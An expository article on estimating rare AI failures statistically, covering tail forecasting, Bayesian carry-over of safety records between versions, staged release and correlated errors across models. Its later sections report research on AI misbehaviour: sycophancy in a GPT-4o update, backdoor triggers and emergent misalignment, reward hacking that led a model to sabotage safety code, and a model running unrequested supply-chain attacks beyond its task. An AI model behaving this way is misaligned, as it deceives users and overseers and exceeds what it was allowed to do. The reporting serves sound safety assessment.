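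Jones and colleagues then take only the ten riskiest queries, convert each one's elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the points should fall close to a straight line. They extend the line to predict the elicitation probability of the riskiest query in 10,000 or 100,000.

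Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here two thirds. The riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest in a million about 6.5%. In a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each, the developer would almost certainly have seen no failure.

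The main experiment used 100,000 machine-written queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. On average, the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so some of the others must have missed by factors of thousands. The method did better with more data, and 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000.

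Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions when given different instructions. The method's average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05 in that test, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

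These results are good evidence that a test can contain measurable signs of failures too rare to appear in it, but they don't show that the straight line continues to the scale of real use. The largest test of the method extrapolated over about three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but could not check this. They also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. This assumption is weakest for deliberate misuse, the subject of the main experiment, because people trying to break a model adapt to its refusals.

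Directly estimating a small elicitation probability, such as one in 10,000, takes tens of thousands of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with importance sampling. The method alters the model's internal activations to make an unsafe variant that gives harmful answers more often, then samples from the variant. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant, so an answer that the variant is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's failure probability. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

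They also measured how misleading a single answer per question can be by asking five small open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once with its most likely wording. When it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

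Small changes in wording also made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each question 25 times without changing its meaning. In one example, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the riskiest rewrite. A tester who used only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from that rewrite by a factor of about 200,000.

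Angell and colleagues then used the estimates from 30% of the rewritten questions to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewrites at random, so many of the other 70% were probably rewordings of questions already in the test. Real users would bring new subjects as well as new wordings. The method also needs access to the model's weights, relies on another AI model to judge harm, and has so far been applied only to single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

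### Harms that a count of conversations misses

Some harms happen only in rare situations, such as when a model controls industrial equipment during an emergency. Suppose such a situation arises in one conversation in ten billion, and the model always causes a disaster when it does. Three billion conversations will include the situation 0.3 times on average, so there is a 74% chance that the record contains no disasters. If the developer's customers then start using the model for this kind of work, and the situation comes to arise in one conversation in a million, there will be about 100 disasters a day among 100 million daily conversations.

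Only the emergencies count as trials here, so ordinary conversations add nothing to the total. To show with 95% confidence that the model acts disastrously in fewer than 1% of such emergencies, the developer needs a record of about 300 with no disastrous action. The developer can stage emergencies in simulation, which may work well if they resemble real ones closely enough.

Other harms, like the attack on Hugging Face, involve many copies at once but count as one event. The natural unit of exposure for these is a day of running the fleet, whether the fleet handles a million conversations that day or a billion. If a version runs for 90 days without a fleet-wide failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 90 per day, so the record is consistent with a rate as high as one such failure a month.

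Showing from the public record alone that a fleet-wide failure happens less than once a century would take 300 years of running the same version without such a failure. A developer could instead run many separate simulated fleets, each large enough for the copies to interact as they would in real use, and count each fleet as a trial.

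## Does a model's record count for the version that replaces it?

Suppose version A of a model has handled three billion conversations without a serious failure, which supports a bound of one failure in a billion. The developer then replaces it with version B. An assessor could treat B as a new system and restart the count at zero. After B's first day, with 100 million clean conversations, the bound would be about one in 33 million. If the assessor let the count continue, the total would be 3.1 billion and the bound 31 times as strict. After a month at that rate, the two bounds would differ only by a factor of two, so the choice matters most just after release.

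When a new version replaces a model, the count of successes and failures can either continue or restart. Ariane 5's engineers in effect let the count continue when they reused software that had flown well on Ariane 4, and that software caused the first launch to fail. Restarting is safer but discards evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, argue that a small change can radically reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, but less so. It is hard to work out how much weight the old record should get.

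### Combining two records

Salako and colleagues add one more ingredient to the records of A and B, which they call confidence in improvement. This is the probability φ that B is no worse than A:

φ = P(X_B ≤ X_A)

Here X_A and X_B are the unknown probabilities of failure on demand. If φ is 100%, the assessor can treat A's clean record as B's. Otherwise, the assessor has to allow for the possibility that the change made failure more likely.

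The assessor needs grounds for φ, and Salako and colleagues describe several. B might be A with some known defects removed, in which case φ depends on how often similar repairs have made similar systems worse. B might come from a better development process, which usually produces better systems but may have produced an unusually poor one this time. The grounds are strongest when B is A plus an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only prevent failures, B fails only on demands where A also fails, so B cannot be worse than A, whatever A's failure probability. Some doubt remains because added safety equipment occasionally causes failures.

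An output filter that can only block an AI model's answers resembles the monitor. Retraining is much harder to fit to any of these cases. It adjusts many weights at once, so a developer who retrains a model to remove one defect cannot assume that everything else stays the same.

The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior. In one example, A is a reactor protection program that has met 100 demands without failing, and B is its new version. The assessor is 70% confident that each version fails at most once in a million demands, and wants to show that B fails at most once in 10,000. If B then passes 10,000 tests, the formula gives 82% confidence in the claim when φ is 80%, and 86% when φ is 99%. Nearly all of the gain comes from testing B, because 100 demands on A are too few to add much.

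### The self-driving car and the second city

The vehicle example in the same paper uses a much longer record. A company has tested a car in City A and wants to deploy it in City B. Only the surroundings change, but the same mathematics applies to a change of software. The company is 90% confident that in each city the car causes at most one fatal event in ten billion miles. It is also 95% confident that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A. It wants to be 95% confident that the car in City B causes at most one fatal event in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers.

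The least favourable prior splits the company's belief into four parts:

| Prior probability | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Meets the strict goal | Meets the strict goal |
| 5% | Almost perfect | Just worse than human drivers |
| 5% | Just worse than human drivers | Just worse than human drivers |
| 5% | Fails constantly | Meets the strict goal |

These four cases are consistent with everything the company said it believed. The car has a 90% probability of meeting the goal in each city, and it does worse in City B only in the second row, which has a 5% probability. "Almost perfect" means one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles, a floor that Salako and colleagues set because catastrophic hardware failures are always possible.

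The first clean mile in City A eliminates the last row. Let n_A and n_B be the clean miles in the two cities, ε the strict goal and p the looser bound. The confidence that City B meets the bound is then very nearly

0.85 e^(−ε(n_A + n_B)) / [0.85 e^(−ε(n_A + n_B)) + 0.05 e^(−p n_B) + 0.05 e^(−p(n_A + n_B))]

The next table uses this formula to show how City A's record affects the claim about City B.

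| Clean miles in City A | Confidence about City B before any driving there | Clean miles needed in City B for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 92.0% | 51 million |
| 460 million | 94.1% | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 93.9% | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 86.2% | 112 million |
| 30 billion | 45.8% | 314 million |

A longer fatality-free record in City A raises the confidence the company can claim in City B, up to about 460 million miles. Beyond that, additional fatality-free miles reduce that confidence. Salako and colleagues find the same reversal with other versions of the stated beliefs, at between 460 and 529 million failure-free runs.

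The second row of the prior causes the decline. A few hundred million clean miles nearly eliminate the third row, because a car slightly worse than human drivers would probably have had a fatality by then. After that, City A's record can only help distinguish a car that meets the strict goal from one that is almost perfect. Over ten billion miles, the car that meets the goal has only a 37% chance of a clean record, while the almost perfect car is practically certain to have one. A longer clean record therefore favours "almost perfect", and the least favourable prior pairs that possibility with a car that is just short of adequate in City B.

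Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject the idea that a car is more likely to fail in a new city because it did superbly in the old one, but they point out that nothing in the company's stated beliefs rules it out. They take such a result as a sign that the assessor may have left out a belief, for example that the chance of an improvement is the same however good A is. With that belief added, a long clean record would leave φ at 95%, and the confidence about City B would level off near 95% instead of falling. This extra claim needs its own evidence. It is easy to defend for an added safety monitor but much harder for a retrained model, because retraining may have disturbed whatever made the old version unusually good.

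No car company will soon drive ten billion miles without a fatality, so the decline has little practical importance for vehicles. An AI model that handles 100 million conversations a day reaches 460 million within five days and ten billion in 100 days, which is within the service life of one version.

The size of φ matters even more. When φ is 99%, about 90 million clean miles in City A are enough for 95% confidence about City B before the car has driven there. If φ is 80%, which is below the company's 90% confidence in the goal, the least favourable prior changes and φ drops out of the formula. City A's record then never helps. The company would start out needing about 87 million clean miles in City B, more than the 75.5 million it would need if it had never tested in City A.

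### Releasing in stages

Developers commonly release a system to a few users, watch it, and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence each stage can support. They replace the usual claim about a failure rate with a more modest one, that the fleet will probably have no accident during a stated amount of future use.

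In the simplest form, the assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. Otherwise it fails on each demand with some unknown probability q. After T_past demands without an accident, the chance of getting through another T_fut demands is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T_past + T_fut)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T_past)]

The method uses whichever q makes this chance smallest, so the result depends only on P and the ratio of future to past use. With P at 90%, a record with no failures supports about 94% confidence that none will occur over a future period five times as long. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future use that the record can cover at a required level of confidence.

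The horizon is an amount of use, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, with P at 92% and a required confidence of 95%. The horizon is five times that record, or 600 vehicle-months, which would last the five vehicles ten years. If the company adds ten vehicles a month, it lasts only about ten months. If the company adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, it lasts more than 15 months. In a fleet that grows at a constant rate from the start, total use rises with the square of time, so a horizon of five times past use lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already been running.

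One approximation covers cars on public roads, where nobody can be confident that the system is faultless. If a developer is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence of no accident during testing, each accident-free period supports three times as much driving in the next. One test car in the first month allows three in the second and nine in the third. The approximation holds for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, and a single accident removes the confidence entirely.

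By the same arithmetic, a small trial of an AI model can add little confidence. Suppose a developer gives a new version 1% of its traffic for a week and then all of it for a week. Future use is then 100 times past use, so the developer must already be almost 95% confident to finish with 95% confidence. Going from 1% to 10% and then to 100% is better, because the use in each step is only about ten times the use before it, and 93% prior confidence is enough for each step.

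Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, rejects this approach. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, even when it starts from a belief that the system is "probably perfect". He extends the objection to phased releases of software updates. An outline of the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), states that testing without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix that. He would build up the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe, and base the testing on it.

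Bishop and colleagues agree with Koopman that confidence in safe operation over a long future must rest mostly on what the assessor knew before testing. They also put a number on Koopman's problem, since a developer that accepts 90% confidence of no accident is accepting up to a 10% chance of one. The two sides disagree about who may accept that risk, because a pedestrian hit during the early stages had no say in the choice of 90%.

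Updates are a problem for both sides. The formula assumes that the failure probability stays the same from one stage to the next, and Bishop and colleagues say that for consumer cars this holds only for short periods between upgrades. They propose showing convincingly that each change leaves the car no less safe. Staged release of a frequently updated system therefore requires confidence that each update is no less safe than the version it replaces, and staged release alone cannot provide that confidence.

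### Miles that span many software releases

Driverless cars offer the largest public record of a system that keeps changing. Waymo, which runs a taxi service in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, versus 3.77 for human drivers in comparable places. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo breaks these rates down by city and by type of crash, but each rate combines miles driven by different versions of the software.

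At least one of those changes followed a safety problem. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Waymo began sending new software to its fleet on 20 December 2023 after two collisions, and later filed a voluntary recall of the old software. The pooled rate still includes collisions caused by the old fault, although that fault may be gone. It also includes the collision-free miles driven on old releases, although a newer release may have lost whatever prevented collisions on those miles.

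If each release has its own constant crash rate and crashes are independent, the total count across releases still follows a Poisson distribution. The pooled rate then correctly estimates the average over the miles those releases drove, and Waymo's confidence intervals are valid for that average. Using it as a forecast requires assuming that the current release is about as safe as the average past one. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and relies on a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

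Pooling the records of all releases could mask a bad one for some time. Suppose the latest release drove the last 10 million of the 271.3 million miles and doubled the injury-crash rate. It would have had about 13 such crashes where 6.7 were expected. Luck alone would produce 13 or more only about 2% of the time, so the release's separate record would look suspicious. The pooled rate, however, would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 crashes per million miles.

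Serious crashes are too rare to estimate a rate for each release separately. Waymo's figures imply about three in the whole record, so the expected number for a typical release of 10 million miles is 0.1. About one release in ten would have a serious crash and the other nine would have none, even if all ten were equally safe. Pooling releases is the only way to get an estimate. Researchers outside the company also pool them; for example, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) combines driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024.

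Koopman has raised the forecasting problem repeatedly. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, the first threat he lists to such calculations is that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate previous experience. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he adds that changes in equipment and operating area have the same effect, so a car that has been safer than human drivers may not remain safer. He also warns that a good total can hide concentrated harm. In his deliberately extreme example, driverless cars cut a country's road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing. An update with that result would count as an improvement if judged only by total deaths.

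Insurers need a forecast, and Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, offers one that falls between pooling everything and starting afresh. Jang calls each release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk" and gives every release its own effect on the crash rate λ:

log λ = baseline + road and weather terms + city effect + release effect + city-and-release effect

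The last term allows a release to do well in Phoenix and badly in San Francisco. The effects are drawn from common distributions, as the valve makers' failure rates were, so estimates for releases with few miles are again pulled more strongly toward the average. Jang fitted the statistical model to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles. Partial pooling predicted clearly better than treating each group alone. A city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, and the pooled estimate received the rest.

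The approach treats releases as exchangeable, so the analyst has to assume how much they differ. Jang's first prior gave forecasts for new cities that spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang replaced it with a narrower one. At the narrower prior's median for the variation between releases, a typical release has a crash rate about 40% above or 30% below the average. Under that assumption, a release that makes the car ten times as dangerous is almost impossible. This may be reasonable for Waymo, which tests each release extensively before it drives passengers, but the changes measured in AI models have sometimes been much larger.

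### How much AI models change between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. GPT-4 got better at questions that need several steps of research, but the share of its programs that ran without editing dropped from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code.

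The first edition of the study tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy appeared to fall from 98% to 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) showed in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The model's default guess had changed, with little sign that it had lost an ability. A customer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would still have seen five times as many working programs in March as in June. Whether B is worse than A depends on what the customer uses it for, so a single φ for a general-purpose model has little meaning. An assessor needs a separate φ for each kind of failure and each kind of use.

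On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well on automated tests before launch, and that the small number of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and launched the update because of the positive results.

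OpenAI thought the problem came from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial, a staged release, failed to catch the problem because it measured success by whether users liked the answers, and the faulty answers scored well. A larger trial with the same measure would have made OpenAI more confident in a worse version.

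Laboratory studies show that even narrow retraining can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original almost never did. On a broader set of questions, the figure was about 6%. In another experiment, they trained a model to behave badly only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, so testing without the phrase would not have revealed the change.

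That training data was deliberately bad, but developers can cause regressions with data that looks harmless. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions, and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the decline.

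MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar blind spot at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents that described how to cheat, then trained it on real coding exercises that it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for AI safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so its good record in conversations did not predict its behaviour in longer tasks.

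Retraining can also repair a model quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, reported that a few hundred good examples undid most of the effect that Betley and colleagues had found. Together these experiments show that a modest amount of training can greatly raise or lower a failure rate. They don't show how often ordinary updates do so, because the researchers chose training data that they expected to be interesting.

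In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It tested a pre-release copy of Astra with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. *GPT-6 Astra Ran Simulated Supply-Chain Attacks in UK Government Tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The tests took place in a simulated environment. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the scope of the task.

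These percentages are consistent with 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol. With those counts, an assessor who began with a uniform prior on each model's attack rate should put the probability that Astra's true rate is no higher than Sol's at about 0.2%. The assessor would have almost no reason to believe that Astra improved on Sol for this behaviour in this test, and Sol's record would be a bad guide to Astra's.

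Completing such an attack takes skill as well as the inclination to try, so part of the rise could come from Astra being the better hacker. The combined rate is the relevant one for estimating the risk of an attack. But predicting whether Astra will overstep its instructions in other work requires knowing how much of the rise came from skill, which can't be worked out from the two percentages.

### What confidence in improvement would be justified?

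An assessor could estimate φ from the results of past updates. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and early May 2025. If the withdrawn update was one of the five and the other four did no harm, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule becomes (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%. If it was a sixth update and the other five did no harm, the estimate is 75%. Both estimates are on the high side, because an update that OpenAI kept may still have made something worse. A φ of 95% would require 18 harmless updates in a row. At one update every two to four months, that would take three to six years.

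In the two-city calculation, a φ of 71% to 75% is too low for A's record to help at all. Some of that severity comes from the least favourable prior. A simpler calculation gives the old record more credit. Suppose that with probability φ, version B meets the bound of one failure in a billion that A's record supports, and that otherwise B has an unknown failure probability q. The developer then tests B on n conversations and sees no failures. A high q would probably have shown up in the test, and a very low q does little harm, so the worst case is a q of about 1/n. The chance that B fails in its next conversation is then at most about

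10⁻⁹ + (1 − φ) / (e × n)

where e is 2.718. The approximation is good when φ is close to 1 and somewhat too low otherwise. The table uses the exact worst case, with a test of a million conversations followed by public use at 100 million a day.

| Assumption about the update | Upper estimate of failures on the first day |
|---|---|
| The old count continues (φ = 100%) | 0.1 |
| φ = 95% | 2 |
| φ = 73% | 12 |
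| The count restarts, with a uniform prior for B | 100 |

Even a φ of 73% cuts the estimate to about an eighth of what it would be if the count restarted. But with a φ of 95%, the estimate is still about 20 times higher than if A's record simply carried over, almost entirely because of the 5% chance that the update did harm.

The developer can reduce the remainder by testing B longer. Ten million conversations without a failure would cut that part of the estimate by a factor of ten. Comparing the two versions directly takes few runs only when failures are common. If the institute's result came from 48 runs per model, it would take about three million runs of each to show equally clearly a similar fivefold rise from one failure in a million to five in a million. All of this assumes that the test counts the right failures. Nobody was checking for sycophancy in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic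 GPT-4o update, so even after a million conversations without a recorded failure, n for that fault would still have been zero.

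## Can different AI models be pooled as a population of designs?

An assessor who doubts that the old version's record applies to the new one can look at how other models have behaved. This approach treats each model as one draw from all the models that developers might have produced, just as the two-level statistical model treats each valve maker as one draw from the possible makers. If a developer had chosen slightly different training data, or used the same data in a different order, it would have released a different model with somewhat different faults. Most members of this population never exist, but a forecast for the next model depends on how much they would vary.

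### Programs drawn at random

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, a method meant to improve reliability. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs all of them on every input and takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million.

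The researchers Eckhardt and Lee explained why teams that never talk to one another still cannot count on independence. They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write. Let h(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x, which measures how difficult x is. The chance that one randomly drawn program fails on a random input is the average of h. The chance that two such programs fail on the same input is

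E[h(X)²] = E[h(X)]² + Var(h(X))

If failures were independent, the right side would contain only its first term. The second term is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, a tenth of all programs fail on each hard input, and none fail on the rest. One program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, but two fail together on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. For AI models, h(x) is the population average of q(x), the probability that one model fails on input x.

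Littlewood and Miller later showed that two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This can happen when their teams use different methods, because the inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the theory to an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. A flaw escapes when the first model makes it and the second misses it. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checker misses the writer's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an independent source. A ratio of one means independence, and a higher ratio means the two models share blind spots.

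John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to one specification for deciding when a missile defence system should launch an interceptor. Each program ran on the same million random inputs, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometric calculations, caused the majority of the shared failures.

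### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and asked each model for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no program, 5 produced one that crashed at once, and 4 produced one that gave a wrong answer in a screening test of 200 cases. They ran the other 48 programs on a million random inputs.

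Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio of programs and took a majority vote within each. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a trio on 131, and 68% of the trios never failed.

The published counts fit a pattern in which eighteen programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed together on 10 more, 429 in total. A trio fails on the 419 inputs whenever at least two of its members belong to the eighteen, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios. Voting could not remove that fault, but it did remove most of the effect of one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, single programs would average about 173 failures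 and trios about 123, so voting would have cut failures by less than a third instead of two thirds.

Most of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

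Here a population of designs does support a forecast. If 18 of 48 programs have a fault, the next program from the same process has roughly a 38% chance of having it. Testing a single program could not give that figure, however extensive the tests. But the 48 programs amount to fewer than 48 independent draws, because they came from at most 23 models and every agent read the same specification. The forecast also applies only to programs that pass the screening test, because the count leaves out the 21 attempts that failed it.

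### How alike different models are

Developers train their models on overlapping text, which may lead different models to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one collection of 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. In another collection of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

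Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also agreed more with one another, even across companies and architectures. Some pairs were near-duplicates for no announced reason. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so an analyst who treated them as two designs would have counted one design twice.

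Shared errors also distort failure counts when one AI model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grader tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A failure count can therefore depend on which company's model did the grading.

Other researchers have measured the correlation between the errors of different models. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 among four small open models on common misconceptions, compared with 0.68 between copies of one model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 0.39 for nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports 0.59 for rough numerical estimates. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568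 events whose outcomes were already known and found an average correlation of 0.77. The last column below gives the effective sample size of ten different models at each correlation.

| Task | Source | Correlation between different models | Ten models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | Begin and colleagues | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Judging sentences | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 2.2 |
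| Numerical estimates | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Forecasts of events | Spiro | 0.77 | 1.3 |

The forecasting figure probably overstates how much the models' faults overlap. If two excellent forecasters both gave an event a 30% chance and it happened, both would be off by 70 percentage points, and their errors would match though neither had a fault. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) has a similar problem. It counts five models as 1.6 independent evaluations, but the calculation uses agreement on all answers, including correct ones, so five perfect models would count as one.

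These correlations matter for pooling because a blind spot shared by every current model doesn't add to the measured differences between them. An analyst could see similar failure rates across current models and wrongly expect a similar rate from a model trained in a new way.

Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and every pair is uncorrelated. This can happen if either zero or two models fail on each question, with the four possible combinations equally likely, and then all three never fail together. It can also happen if either one or three models fail on each question, again with four equally likely combinations, and then all three fail together on a quarter of the questions.

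Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for joint failures among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The size of this gap is uncertain because 17 is a small count and a wrong entry in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Chen found a similar excess on programming tasks.

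Voting across models is less effective when they fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 91% correctly. For 98% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and could outvote the rest.

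Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models would make the same mistakes without looking at their failures. They collected many answers from 38 models to the same 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a file compressor, because texts that share patterns compress better together. Pairs of models with fewer shared patterns made the same mistakes less often on ten unrelated sets of test questions. On a scale where zero is the level expected by chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar.

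The prediction is weak. After allowing for capability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation. Still, an analyst could use such a measure to group models by behaviour, since company names are a poor guide. To estimate error, Tieman and Markou resampled models rather than pairs. This avoids the common mistake of treating the 703 pairs among their 38 models as independent, when pairs that share a model are not.

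### Training the same model again

The most direct way to sample the models a developer might have produced is to train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. McCoy, Min and Linzen did this on a small scale in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020). They took one pre-trained language model, BERT, and trained it 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small added component.

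The 100 models had nearly identical accuracy on the usual test, between 83.6% and 84.8%, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentences with the subject and object swapped. In these cases, a model had to recognise, for example, that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The usual test did not constrain this behaviour, so it varied by chance from run to run.

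If frontier models vary in this way, two training runs could pass the same release tests and still have very different failure rates in situations the tests left out. The experiment can't show how large the effect is in frontier models, because BERT is tiny by current standards and only the final stage of training varied. Repeating a full frontier training run would take enormous amounts of computing, so direct evidence is likely to remain scarce.

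Running one finished model repeatedly is much cheaper, but it measures only the variation between runs of that model. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents run a business in a simulated marketplace, with ten runs per model. Differences between models accounted for 64.8% of the variation in final wealth, and differences between runs of the same model for 35.2%. More runs would average out the variation between runs, but they would not show how much of the variation between models came from training data, training method or the seed.

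### Generations that improve

A population of models also changes with time. An analyst who knows the release dates of ten models will expect different failure rates from the first and the last, so the models are not exchangeable. Whether later models fail more or less often depends on the type of failure. They usually make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks more often than its predecessor in the British government's tests.

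Models may also become more similar as they become more capable. Ross and colleagues compared the trading decisions of seven models in 64 situations, after removing the part of each decision that responded correctly to the price. What remained was more strongly correlated in more capable pairs, while sharing a provider made no detectable difference. With 21 pairs from only seven models, this is modest evidence, but it agrees with the much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues. A correlation measured on older models may therefore underestimate the correlation between their successors.

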